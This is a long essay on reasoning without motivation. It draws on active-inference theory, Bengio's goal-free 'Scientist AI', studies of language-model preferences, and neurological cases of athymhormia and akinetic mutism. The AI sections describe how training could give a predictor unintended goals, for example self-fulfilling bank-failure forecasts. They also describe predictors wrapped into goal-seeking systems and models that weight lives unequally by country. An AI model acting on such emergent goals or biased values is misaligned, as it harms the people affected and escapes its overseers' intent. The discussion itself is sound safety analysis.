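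Junker and colleagues argue that the creature in the usual models has desires as well as beliefs, and that calling its preferences "beliefs" doesn't make them beliefs. These models store what the creature has learned about its surroundings separately from the outcomes it prefers. They imagine a creature that prefers seeing red but finds only blue everywhere. It learns to expect blue and still prefers red. Its expectations can change without its preferences changing, and vice versa, so it has beliefs and desires in Hume's sense. *Active Inference* (2026) divides the model in the same way, with belief-like states that estimate hidden facts and desire-like states that rank observations.

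One group of researchers tried to avoid a separate system by having the creature learn its preferences from how often it experiences things. Junker and colleagues compare the result to a tourist who picks dishes at random, notices he has eaten spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes he must like it, and eats it for the rest of his life. In the original simulations, a creature that ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal came to prefer the obstacles.

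The newer theory has a surprising consequence for a mind without preferences. If the creature regards all of *n* possible outcomes as equally good, the equation becomes

expected free energy = log *n* − expected information gain.

Log *n* is the same for every plan, so the creature will choose the plan it expects to learn the most from. Junker and colleagues also say that, without preferred outcomes, it chooses the plan that reduces the most uncertainty. So a totally indifferent thinker stops thinking in Russell and Wefald's theory but spends all her time investigating in Friston's. The results differ because the theorists define the quantity that the mind is supposed to improve differently, and Friston's definition includes curiosity from the start, so neither result is a discovery about indifferent minds.

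To remove the curiosity as well, we would have to stop the creature from choosing between plans. It could still use what it knew to interpret whatever reached its senses, and update its beliefs accordingly, because those calculations don't involve preferences. The model therefore coherently describes a mind that perceives and infers without motivation, but not one that investigates anything. It can't show whether a brain could work this way.

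### Building a reasoner without goals

Some AI researchers want to separate reasoning from motivation by design. In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain the world without trying to change it, because they fear that a very capable AI with goals might pursue them against our interests. In June, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the system, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). LawZero bases the design on the principle that understanding of any depth "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds".

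Scientist AI would have two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions. Because several theories may fit, the answer is a probability averaged over them:

probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the answer if the theory is true × probability of the theory given the data).

Suppose a firm's accounts are £90 out. The system assigns a probability of 0.7 to someone having swapped two digits and 0.3 to an invoice being missing. When asked whether the mistake is on page nine, it calculates a probability of 0.9 if digits were swapped and 0.2 if an invoice is missing. Its answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The calculation doesn't include how good or bad it would be for the mistake to be there.

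Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, would say that such a system lacks part of intelligence. They argue that a purely predictive model learns how symbols go together but doesn't rank any of them as good or bad, and so can't pursue a goal. LawZero could accept this description but deny that the model's intelligence is missing anything. Ma and Narayanan make motivation part of their definition of intelligence, so their argument can't show that understanding requires it. Their definition is also easy to meet, since they allow that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent.

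Yudkowsky's 2005 objection is more troublesome. No computer could consider every possible theory about the accounts, so something must choose which ones to examine. The system could spend most of its effort on theories that already seem likely. But a firm might care much more about a small chance of fraud than about a large chance of a clerical error. If the system examines fraud more closely for that reason, it is using somebody's values. These could be the firm's values, supplied with the question, and the system needn't share them. A detective can likewise investigate the theft of a necklace because a client cares about it.

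Training could also introduce goals. Suppose a forecasting system has to say publicly whether a bank will fail. If it says the bank is safe, the chance of failure is 20 per cent. If it says the bank will fail, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90 per cent. The first forecast would be right 80 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent, so training that rewards accuracy after publication would favour predicting failure, which makes failure more likely. The system would behave as though it had a goal concerning banks, although nobody gave it one. The designers could remove this incentive by asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but the answer might not hold once customers did see it.

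A system can also supply the reasoning for a goal that it doesn't have. If a person repeatedly asks a perfect predictor what a chess master would play and makes that move, they will win a lot of games. Together, the person and the predictor form a system that seeks to win, like Schopenhauer's lame man on the shoulders of a blind one. A simple program could take the person's place. This doesn't refute Bengio's claim that the predictor itself has no goals, but it means that a mind without motivation may be easy to make part of one that has it.

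In July 2026, the nonprofit LawZero released a mathematical argument for the safety of its design, in a paper called "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor". LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), warns that AI systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone intending it. A proof about an ideal predictor would not show that a trained network behaves like one. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and said that such resources would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. The project therefore isn't yet evidence that anyone has built a powerful reasoner without goals.

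### Whether language models have preferences

Existing language models come close to what Smigrodzki had in mind in one respect, because they answer when someone prompts them and otherwise do nothing. Developers first train them to predict text, then usually train them further on people's judgements about which responses are better. Researchers disagree about whether either kind of training gives a model preferences of its own.

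Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by repeatedly asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They then tried to give each outcome a number, so that the differences between the numbers would predict the choices. If a model picks tea over coffee 80 per cent of the time, and coffee over water 80 per cent of the time, a simple version of this method predicts that it will pick tea over water about 95 per cent of the time. The method wouldn't fit a model that answered at random or had circular preferences, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. It fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and some of the values that emerged were disturbing, such as giving different weights to the lives of people from different countries.

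These results show that the models' answers are more orderly than many people expected, but orderly answers aren't necessarily evidence of desires. A model's answers about which of two mountains is higher would also fit on a single scale, but they wouldn't show that it wants mountains to be high. A model might rank outcomes by predicting what a helpful assistant, or the average author of its training text, would say about them, in which case it would have beliefs about values. To show that it has desires, we would need evidence that the ranking affects what it does when nobody is asking it to rank anything.

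The way researchers ask also matters, because a forced choice makes a model pick an option even if it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers to surveys of cultural values were unstable when the format of the questions changed. People's answers depend on wording too, so this doesn't prove that the models have no preferences, but it makes any single set of questions weak evidence that they do.

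*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour. Models moved around a virtual environment and chose topics of conversation, sometimes with costs or rewards attached to the choices. Stated preferences and behaviour often agreed. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the preferences seem to guide behaviour as well as answers about preferences. But a model that predicts how a character with certain tastes would talk could also predict how that character would move, so the agreement doesn't settle whether the tastes belong to the model.

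Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that our intuitions about whether a reasoner needs goals are unreliable, because every intelligence we knew before AI came from biological evolution. In animals, reasoning has always come with drives such as hunger and fear, so we may expect such drives wherever we find reasoning.

Yudkowsky's argument combined choosing a problem with choosing how to work on it. Language models separate the two, whatever we conclude about their preferences. A person or another program decides which problem a model will work on, and habits from its training guide which steps it tries and when it stops. The model can therefore reason at length about a question without having judged it worth asking. This makes Smigrodzki's prediction look better than it did in 2005. But a system that waits for questions is less useful for many jobs than one that can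 carry on by itself, so developers now put models inside programs that give them a goal, feed back the results of each step and prompt them to continue. If this is how athymhormia "washes out" of AI, it is happening partly because people add the missing drive from outside.

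## Patients who think when prompted but start nothing themselves

Smigrodzki got his idea of intelligence without drive from reports about people with damage deep in the brain. These patients are awake and can move, and most answer questions sensibly. When left alone, they do almost nothing, and many say they think nothing either. They are the nearest real counterparts to the bookkeeper without wants.

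Doctors have described the condition several times under different names. In 1922 the French psychiatrists Maurice Dide and Paul Guiraud coined "athymhormia", from Greek words for mood and impulse, for a loss of vitality they saw in some patients with schizophrenia. In the 1980s French neurologists found much the same condition after damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain better known for their role in movement. They called it psychic akinesia, loss of psychic self-activation or auto-activation deficit.

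### Some of the patients

Michel Habib and Michel Poncet published two cases in 1988, and *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes them again in English. One patient was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work as early as three in the morning. Within a few weeks he lost interest in nearly everything, and he had not improved seven years later. He still did some of his teaching, but only as a routine. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said. He would sit silent and motionless in front of his neurologist until he was asked a question, then answer it briefly and appropriately. The neurologist always ended up asking what he had been thinking about while he sat there, and the professor always said that he had been thinking of nothing.

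The professor's memory was intact and his intellectual level high. He did badly only on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person must work out a rule for sorting cards by being told whether each choice is right or wrong. After 50 trials he still hadn't found the first rule. Scans showed that several tiny strokes on both sides of his brain had mainly damaged the caudate nucleus, one of the basal ganglia.

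His remark about doing things because he ought to is awkward for Hume's followers, who think that judging you ought to do something can't move you without a desire. They can answer that the patient still had a weak desire to do his duty, or that he was carrying on out of habit, which is roughly how he described his teaching.

The other patient, a 64-year-old retired police officer, had changed just as abruptly. He made no plans and showed no concern for himself or his family. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. He too reported having no thoughts. Yet he was fully conscious and knew where he was. His test scores were in the normal range, except for moderate impairment on tests of frontal lobe function.

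*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) had already described three people who developed the condition after poisoning that affected the brain. They had normal intellectual abilities and little or no difficulty moving. All three had damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in the globus pallidus, which is also part of the basal ganglia. Their inertia lifted when somebody prompted them.

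In Marseille, Ali-Chérif and colleagues saw three more patients, all of whom had breathed carbon monoxide. One was a 19-year-old woman. Her parents left her on a bench in their Corsican village one morning to rest before going home, and found her in the same place after sunset. Another time she lay down under a beach umbrella and stayed there as the shade moved away, until she was badly sunburnt. Sunburn often starts to hurt only later, so we can't infer from this that she had lost even the wish to avoid pain.

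These patients don't seem depressed. Depressed people feel sad and dwell on unhappy thoughts, whereas these patients report neither sadness nor thoughts. Their condition also differs from adynamia, which Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020) describe in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*. People with adynamia often know what they want to do, and talk about their plans, but lack the drive to begin. The professor and the police officer seem to have lost much of their desire as well as their drive, although the main evidence that they lacked desires is that they didn't express or pursue any.

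### Whether their minds are really empty

A blank mind is hard to verify. In *Auto-Activation Deficit*, Laplane and Dubois (2001) regard the feeling of emptiness as typical of the syndrome but admit that it can be difficult to recognise. Healthy people report blank minds too, and Andrillon and Demertzi (2025) point out in *Where is my mind* that researchers have defined the experience in very different ways. Someone who says "I was thinking of nothing" may have had no thoughts, or had thoughts that he didn't notice or has forgotten. A patient with no drive may also say "nothing" because it is the answer that takes the least effort.

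A sleep study gives some reason to take patients' reports of a blank mind seriously. In *Can we still dream when the mind is blank*, Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013) examined patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides (13 patients, according to Live Science). The researchers woke them from REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly, and asked what had been on their minds. Some reported dreams, including patients who described their minds as blank during the day. So these patients could notice, remember and report an experience. If they had been having thoughts all day, they should have been able to report some of those too, at least when asked straight away.

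Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) attributes the dreams to a "bottom-up" process, in which lower parts of the brain stimulate the higher ones. On that explanation, the patient's own brain provides a stimulus during sleep, much as an examiner provides one from outside. The dreams show that mental activity can begin in these patients without a question from anyone, though dreaming isn't reasoning.

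### A loop that drives other loops

Several parallel loops connect the basal ganglia with the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Signals travel from part of the frontal cortex to the striatum, which includes the caudate nucleus and the putamen. They then pass through the globus pallidus and the thalamus and return to the frontal cortex. One loop is mainly for movement and another mainly for planning and thinking. The limbic loop passes through the lower parts of the striatum and globus pallidus, where it receives signals about what things are worth and what happened in the past.

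Habib suggests a speculative model in which the loops are like three gears, with the limbic gear turning the other two. When the limbic gear breaks, the gears for movement and thought still work, but they turn only when an outside stimulus sets them going. The model explains why a patient can lose spontaneous movement and spontaneous thought together while keeping the ability to move and think.

The evidence that a circuit is involved is better than the evidence for how it works. Damage at different points on the circuit produces nearly the same condition. One of Habib's patients had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus and, several years later, another in the opposite frontal lobe, in the fibres that connect it to the striatum. The syndrome appeared only after the second stroke, when the circuit was broken on both sides. Surgeons have also caused it by accident. *Bilateral pallidotomy for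 treatment of Parkinson's disease induced corticobulbar syndrome* reports a randomised trial in which destroying part of the globus pallidus on both sides induced psychic akinesia. Surgeons could avoid this by destroying tissue on one side and electrically stimulating the other.

However, most people with damage in these regions keep their drive. Bhatia and Marsden reviewed published cases in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994). They found abulia, a general loss of will and initiative, in 28 per cent of people with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10 per cent of those with damage to the lentiform nucleus (the putamen and globus pallidus).

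Laplane thought instead that the basal ganglia normally keep the frontal cortex active, and that the patients' frontal lobes were underactive. In 1989 his group reported moderately reduced frontal activity in patients with damage to both pallidal regions. Much of problem solving depends on the frontal cortex, so if Laplane is right, the patients' ability to reason may be weakened as well as unused. Habib replies that the police officer had normal blood flow in his frontal lobes. But blood flow at rest is a crude measure, and normal flow in the cortex doesn't guarantee normal thinking, as a stroke patient described below demonstrates.

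### LD, whose drive came back

If reasoning and drive depend on different loops, one should be able to recover without the other. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) reports something close to this in a patient followed for three years. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he neither spoke nor acted unless someone stimulated him. When asked about his state of mind, he said it was completely empty. He thought he might have feelings if something exceptionally intense happened, but the doctors couldn't provoke any.

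LD's damage was on both sides of the brain, mostly in the upper part of the basal ganglia and especially in the putamen. It spared most of the lower striatum, which belongs to the limbic loop. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, had no visible effect on his inertia even at 750 milligrams a day, and two other drugs didn't help either.

Three years later he was choosing films to watch and shopping regularly. He reported more feelings and thoughts. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 per cent since the fifteenth month. But he still couldn't plan anything complicated without help, and most of his test results had hardly changed.

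| Test | Healthy people | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (reasoning about patterns) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Naming the rules behind groups of cards | 14 ± 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Words recalled unaided | 39 ± 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Words recalled with or without hints | 46 ± 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct ways found of sorting cards | 15 ± 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |

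The most useful score here is from Raven's matrices, a test in which a person works out which piece completes a pattern. LD's score was average at 15 months, when he had very little drive. If lack of motivation had been holding back his reasoning, he should have scored higher at 36 months, when his drive had returned. He scored seven points lower, a difference too small to mean much.

His memory also depended on prompts. He could recall most of the words on a list with hints, but few without them. His unaided recall didn't improve when he began to do things for himself, so needing a prompt to retrieve a word and needing a prompt to get out of a chair may have different causes.

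Two results point the other way. LD produced three times as many words for a given letter at 36 months as at 15, and found 50% more ways to sort the cards. Riveros and colleagues consider these improvements slight. But both tests require a person to keep coming up with answers after a single instruction, so we would expect more drive to help. Practice might also explain the improvements, and there are too few scores to tell.

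*Loss of psychic self-activation after paramedian bithalamic infarction* (Engelborghs et al., 2000), which Habib quotes at length, describes a 58-year-old travelling salesman who recovered in the opposite way. After two small strokes in the thalamus, he lost all interest in his business and his visitors, said he had no thoughts, and stayed in bed each morning until someone urged him to get up. At first he also had trouble with memory and abstract reasoning. These problems gradually disappeared over the next 12 months, but his inertia did not change.

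The two men form a rough double dissociation. The salesman recovered his reasoning but not his drive, while LD recovered much of his drive but not his ability to plan. Riveros and colleagues also cite a patient with damage to the lower globus pallidus who had a disorder of behaviour but no difficulty with planning and similar tasks, and another with damage to the upper part who had the reverse. The comparison isn't as strict as Shallice would want, since the doctors used different tests. It also separates drive from planning, not from reasoning in general, because LD's reasoning about patterns was normal all along. No patient in this group lost all reasoning and kept his drive.

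### When thinking suffers too

Other patients lose more of their ability to think. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who had a stroke in both halves of the thalamus and the right putamen. The patient lost self-activation, had trouble with planning and mental control, and confabulated, which means sincerely reporting things that never happened. Scans showed reduced blood flow in the damaged regions but not in the cortex. This case weakens Habib's appeal to the police officer's normal scan.

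Confabulation is a particular problem for the idea that these patients can think normally but don't start on their own. If that were their only deficit, they would say nothing or answer correctly. This patient gave false answers, so the ability to form or check answers was also impaired. But the stroke had destroyed several structures, and the confabulation and the loss of drive may have come from damage to different ones.

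The same difficulty affects a more recent case. In *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder*, Li, Chen and Wang (2026) described a 45-year-old woman who stopped speaking and no longer did housework of her own accord, though she still ate and washed by herself. Her doctors classed her condition as akinetic mutism, a more severe loss of speech and movement. On admission she was drowsy, and her calculation, comprehension and recent memory were all impaired. Tears in the arteries of her neck had starved both globus pallidus regions of blood, and she had also had a seizure.

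Doctors widened one of the arteries with a stent. Forty days later her memory was intact and she could do most of her housework, but she remained reserved and rarely took the initiative with other people. Her thinking seems to have recovered more fully than her drive, as the salesman's did. But the report includes no scores from formal tests of reasoning, and the drowsiness and the seizure could explain much of her early confusion.

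### Money and instructions

The case reports rely on doctors' impressions of what a patient wants. Schmidt and colleagues measured this more directly with a hand grip in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008). They gave patients with auto-activation deficit two tasks. In one, the patients squeezed with different amounts of force as instructed. In the other, they could win different sums of money, depending on how hard they squeezed. The patients adjusted their grip to the instructions but not to the money.

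Healthy people squeeze harder when there is more to win, as 29 volunteers did in *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* (2026). Ordinary stroke patients in *To engage or not engage* (2023) had a weaker grip than healthy people, but a larger reward strengthened it by a similar amount. So having had a stroke doesn't explain why the patients with auto-activation deficit ignored the money.

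Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, showed healthy people pictures of the sum at stake, sometimes in a way that left them unable to report how much it was. They still squeezed a handgrip harder for the larger sum. Turning a reward into effort apparently takes no deliberate reasoning, so a patient could lose this ability and still reason properly about the money.

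*Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes a proposal by the neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois that the damage may stop a reward from becoming connected with the behaviour that would obtain it. On their account, patients can still respond emotionally to a situation. If Levy and Dubois are right, these patients resemble the imaginary Listful, who are pleased to get what they like but no more likely to pursue it.

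### Treating KD with dopamine

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man, before and after treatment. Strokes had damaged the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. He had been outgoing, but after the strokes he asked no questions in conversation and spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. His IQ was normal, and he wasn't depressed.

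In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and then had to look at a target. The sooner he looked after the light turned green, the more he won, but looking too early cost him 10p. It takes about a fifth of a second to start an eye movement, so anyone who wants the largest prizes has to gamble by starting before the light turns green. Healthy men made 42 per cent of their movements early, and half of these were well timed. KD made only 8 per cent early, and 2.2 per cent of all his movements were well timed. He won 14p per trial, compared with 18p for the healthy men.

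Adam and colleagues acknowledge that KD might have disliked the risk of a fine. A second test had no fine. Targets appeared on the left or right, and only one side paid. On average, healthy people looked at targets on the paying side 13 milliseconds faster than at targets on the other side, but KD was no faster on either side.

An hour after his first dose of levodopa, KD looked at the paying side 27 milliseconds faster. In the test with the lights, his early movements rose from 14 per cent in the first hundred trials to 43 per cent in the last hundred. His preference for the paying side disappeared after four weeks off the drug, so practice can't fully explain it. He then took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. His winnings rose to 27.3p per trial, as much as the best of the healthy men. He talked more spontaneously and found a job, and his apathy score fell from 8 out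 of 12 to 4, within the normal range.

This is good evidence that a drug can restore responsiveness to rewards in someone whose intelligence was normal throughout his apathy. But KD is a single case, he took no placebo for comparison, and his condition was milder than the professor's. LD took levodopa for the same purpose, and it did not help.

### Whether the reasoning is intact

Many neurologists conclude that these patients have intact reasoning and lack only something to start it. Laplane and Dubois say that outside stimulation can totally reverse the deficit and produce normal responses. The professor's high intellectual level and LD's average score on Raven's matrices support this conclusion.

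A sceptic would argue that a mind that can't prompt itself has lost part of its ability to reason. In nearly every intelligence test the examiner does the prompting, choosing each problem and saying when to start, so a patient can do well without ever having to decide what to ask. The card sorting test leaves more of this to the patient, who has to think up a rule, try it and think of another when it fails. The professor couldn't find the first rule in 50 attempts, and LD and the police officer also did badly.

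LD's recovery is evidence against the sceptic's explanation of those scores. By the third year he was starting many things himself, but he still found only three rules in the card sorting test, compared with two before and about five in healthy people. His difficulty seems to have come from damage to the planning loop, which lies close to the limbic loop in the basal ganglia. The professor may have had slight damage of the same kind.

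The sceptic has a better case about long problems. Ali-Chérif and colleagues found that their patients' activities tended to stop unless someone kept them going, and Palmisano and colleagues say that brain-injured people often need further cues to finish a task. So a patient might stall partway through a long division like Seli's. We could test this by giving him a sum that takes ten minutes and leaving the room. If he could finish it only with someone beside him saying "go on", he would still understand each step, and by the definitions used here he would lack volition, not cognition. But on his own he couldn't work out anything that took longer than the effect of a prompt.

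Even if the professor could work through a long sum, he would still lack a normal part of reasoning, which is coming up with questions of his own. He had been a respected scientist, but in seven years he never asked his neurologist a single question. He could still answer questions, but nobody can do science without asking them. These patients therefore show that a person can still draw conclusions after losing most of his drive, but not that he can still inquire into anything.

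### What the prompt supplies

A patient who adds two numbers when an examiner asks him to may be doing it because he wants to oblige her. If so, he isn't an example of reasoning without motivation, because her request gave him a goal and he reasons for as long as he has it.

It seems more likely that questions prompted the police officer to answer, much as a plate of food prompted him to eat, than that he wanted to please the examiner. He didn't ask for food after a day without eating, and he showed no concern for his family. He could still have wanted to please the examiner, but it would be odd for that desire to survive the loss of his hunger and affection.

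If a nurse's prompting makes a man want to get dressed, he should also carry on after the nurse leaves, because on Smith's account a desire tends to last until it is satisfied. The salesman stopped whatever he was doing as soon as the encouragement stopped. He could have had a very brief desire that each prompt renewed, but the only evidence for it would be the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

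The experiments suggest that it may be easier to prompt a patient to do a particular thing than to get him to pursue an aim. Schmidt's patients could squeeze as hard as they were instructed to. KD was told to make as much money as possible, which gave him a goal but left him to find the means. He looked at the targets as the task required, but he didn't do what would have won him the most. An examiner who asks "What is 17 plus 25?" may likewise be giving the patient a trigger and a topic without making him want anything.

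Habit could also help explain why these patients think when prompted. After decades of answering questions, an adult may begin to add as soon as he hears two numbers. Yudkowsky expected something similar of his own reflexes.

One could object that trying to get a sum right is already a kind of wanting, so the patient wants the right answer for the few seconds it takes him to find it. The tests can't rule out a want this small. It would help to know whether patients notice and correct their own mistakes without being told to. A patient who did so would be showing some concern for the truth, even if he cared about nothing else, and Bilgrami would therefore count him as a thinker.

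### Counting to a multiple of nine

Some patients do start repetitive thoughts, such as counting, by themselves. One patient Laplane's group described felt an "absolute necessity" to count until reaching a multiple of nine. Two of the three patients in the 1984 paper had repetitive behaviour that resembled compulsions, and LD had a mild habit of counting and checking.

Counting to a multiple of nine is unprompted thinking. The patient does some arithmetic without an examiner, keeping track of the numbers and recognising when to stop. This contradicts the strongest descriptions of the syndrome, according to which patients have no spontaneous mental activity. These patients are also poor examples of minds without motivation, because someone who feels they *have* to reach a certain number is being moved towards an outcome. That is motivation in the broad sense used here, even if the patient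 takes no pleasure in counting and sees no point in it.

Habib notes that the compulsions aren't essential to the diagnosis, and neither of his first two patients seems to have had them. The professor is therefore a better candidate for a mind that reasons with almost no motivation. The counting shows that a train of thought can start and continue in a person who has lost nearly all his ordinary interests. Although the arithmetic is correct, he has no use for the answer, so the thinking may be of little value to him.

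## Patients who cannot respond: understanding and intention without behaviour

The professor and the police officer answered when someone spoke to them, so their doctors could find out what they still understood, but other patients don't respond. Suppose a man with a severe brain injury lies with his eyes open and does nothing when a doctor asks him to squeeze her hand. He may not have understood her. He may have understood but formed no intention to squeeze, which would be cognition without volition. Or he may be trying to squeeze but unable to move his hand.

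### Conditions that look alike at the bedside

*Locked–in Syndrome in a Nigerian male with Multiple Sclerosis* defines locked-in syndrome as paralysis of all four limbs and loss of articulate speech in someone who remains conscious. Most patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in the 1990s by blinking one eye when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted.

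Patients with akinetic mutism can move but hardly ever do. Arnts, van Erp and colleagues (2020), in *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism*, describe people who are awake and aware but seem indifferent to pain, thirst and hunger. The condition is the extreme form of the loss of initiative seen in the professor. Occasional actions show that these patients' muscles work. A patient may swat a fly, according to *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury*, or pick up a ringing phone, which neurologists call the telephone effect. The patient may even talk to the caller, but falls silent again when the call ends.

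Disorders of consciousness include coma, in which patients keep their eyes closed and cannot be woken. Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, sleep and wake but show no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show some signs, such as following a moving object with their eyes, and may or may not respond to commands.

| Condition | Aware | Able to move | Starts actions |
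|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in syndrome | Yes | Usually only the eyes | Yes, with the eyes |
| Akinetic mutism | Apparently | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Vegetative state | No sign of it | Only reflexes, as far as anyone can see | No |
| Minimally conscious state | Partly, or at times | To some extent | Sometimes |

Doctors can easily confuse these conditions. *Case Report: Catatonic Stupor in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* describes a man who lay still with his eyes shut after a brain haemorrhage, and whose doctors thought he was in a coma. Several days later, a junior doctor casually asked him to open his mouth and was shocked to find him awake and fully aware. The bleeding had destroyed the nerves that open the eyes, and he had lost nearly all initiative. He answered with gestures when prompted but never tried to attract anyone's attention, even to ask for help, so for days nobody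 noticed that he could understand them.

### Having nothing to say

The neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns and his colleagues introduced the term "akinetic mutism" in 1941. Their patient was a 14-year-old girl with a cyst in a fluid-filled space in the middle of her brain. Her eyes followed people, but she barely moved or spoke. When Cairns pushed a needle towards the cyst to drain it, she made a loud noise and then gave her name, age and address. Once the cyst was empty, she was alert and intelligent again.

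She had evidently kept her knowledge and her ability to speak while she wasn't using them. It is unclear whether she had been thinking, because afterwards she remembered nothing of her time in hospital. She may have had thoughts and forgotten them. She may also have been less than fully conscious, since Jennett reports in *The Vegetative State* that Cairns's team used the term for an intermittent depression of consciousness.

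In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a patient who could later remember her illness. The biologist Francis Crick retells the case in *A Postscript on Free Will*, an appendix to his 1994 book. After damage to the inner surface of her frontal lobes, the woman lay quietly in bed with an alert expression. She followed people with her eyes and nodded in reply to questions, but said nothing of her own accord. She could repeat sentences, though very slowly. A month later she had largely recovered. She said she had been able to follow conversations but hadn't joined in because she had "nothing to say". Her mind, she reported, had been "empty", and this hadn't upset her.

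The patient seems to have had no thoughts of her own to express. Crick first thought that she had lost her will, but if that were all she had lost, we would expect her to have had plenty to say and been unable to start saying it. Damasio came to believe that patients like her do no real thinking or reasoning, and Arnts and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a patient who said that "nothing ever came to mind".

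That goes further than the woman's own account, because following a conversation requires a good deal of cognition. If a visitor says that he missed the last bus and his feet hurt, the listener has to work out that he walked. So the woman may have kept drawing the small inferences needed to understand other people, while no longer starting any trains of thought herself. Her memory of following conversations could be mistaken, but she also nodded at the time.

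Another patient's case suggests that wants can survive a long period in which they have no effect. *Episodically Remitting Akinetic Mutism Following Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* describes a man who stayed wherever people put him and made no effort to eat or go to the toilet, though he answered questions and followed simple commands. His old personality occasionally came back. Once, he asked about changes in his life, particularly the sale of his beloved fishing boat. After a night's sleep he was mute and motionless again. Later, his personality returned several times after epileptic seizures.

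He probably loved the boat all along, since it is unlikely that he lost that love, regained it for a day and lost it again overnight. It may have been a standing desire that his brain couldn't turn into thought or action. If so, akinetic mutism is better evidence about minds without volition than about minds without motivation.

Crick located the will in or near the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that the woman's stroke had damaged. A later study partly supports him. BIDMC's *Free Thinking* (2018) reports that Ryan Darby, Michael Fox and colleagues collected 28 published cases of akinetic mutism. The injuries were in many different places, but all were in regions functionally connected to the anterior cingulate, meaning that activity in the two normally rises and falls together. However, Arnts and colleagues point out that surgeons treating psychiatric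 illness have destroyed part of this region on both sides of the brain without causing akinetic mutism. The disorder probably results from damage to a wider network. That network also handles motivation, so its location doesn't tell us whether these patients lack wants or only the ability to act on them.

### Following commands in a scanner

Doctors test for understanding by giving a command and watching for a movement. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues gave commands that required no movement to a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a traffic accident. They put her in a functional MRI scanner, which detects changes in blood oxygen as parts of the brain become more active. At some points they asked her to imagine playing tennis, and at others to imagine walking through the rooms of her home.

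In healthy people, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. Imagining a walk through a house activates regions that deal with places and routes. The team used both tasks because a brain might respond to any speech, but a person following instructions should show the matching pattern after each command. The woman did, and her activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers.

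In 2010, Martin Monti, Owen and others reported results from 54 patients, 23 diagnosed as vegetative and 31 as minimally conscious. Five could produce the expected brain activity on command. Four of the five had been diagnosed as vegetative, although further bedside tests then found some sign of awareness in two of them.

The researchers then asked one of the five, a young man, simple questions about his family, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine tennis for one answer and his home for the other. He answered five of the six questions correctly, and the scan showed no clear activity on the sixth. Someone guessing would get five out of five right about 3 per cent of the time. To answer, he had to understand the question, recall the fact, remember which scene stood for "yes" and keep imagining it until told to stop. This is a short piece of reasoning, and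 his behaviour at the bedside had given no sign that he could do it.

When a patient's brain activity follows commands but their behaviour shows no response, researchers now call the condition cognitive motor dissociation. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) measured how common it is in 353 adults at six centres. Some had functional MRI, some had EEG (which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp), and about a third had both.

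| Patients | Number tested | Responded on MRI or EEG | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No response to commands at the bedside** | 241 | 60 | 25% |
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 | 20% |
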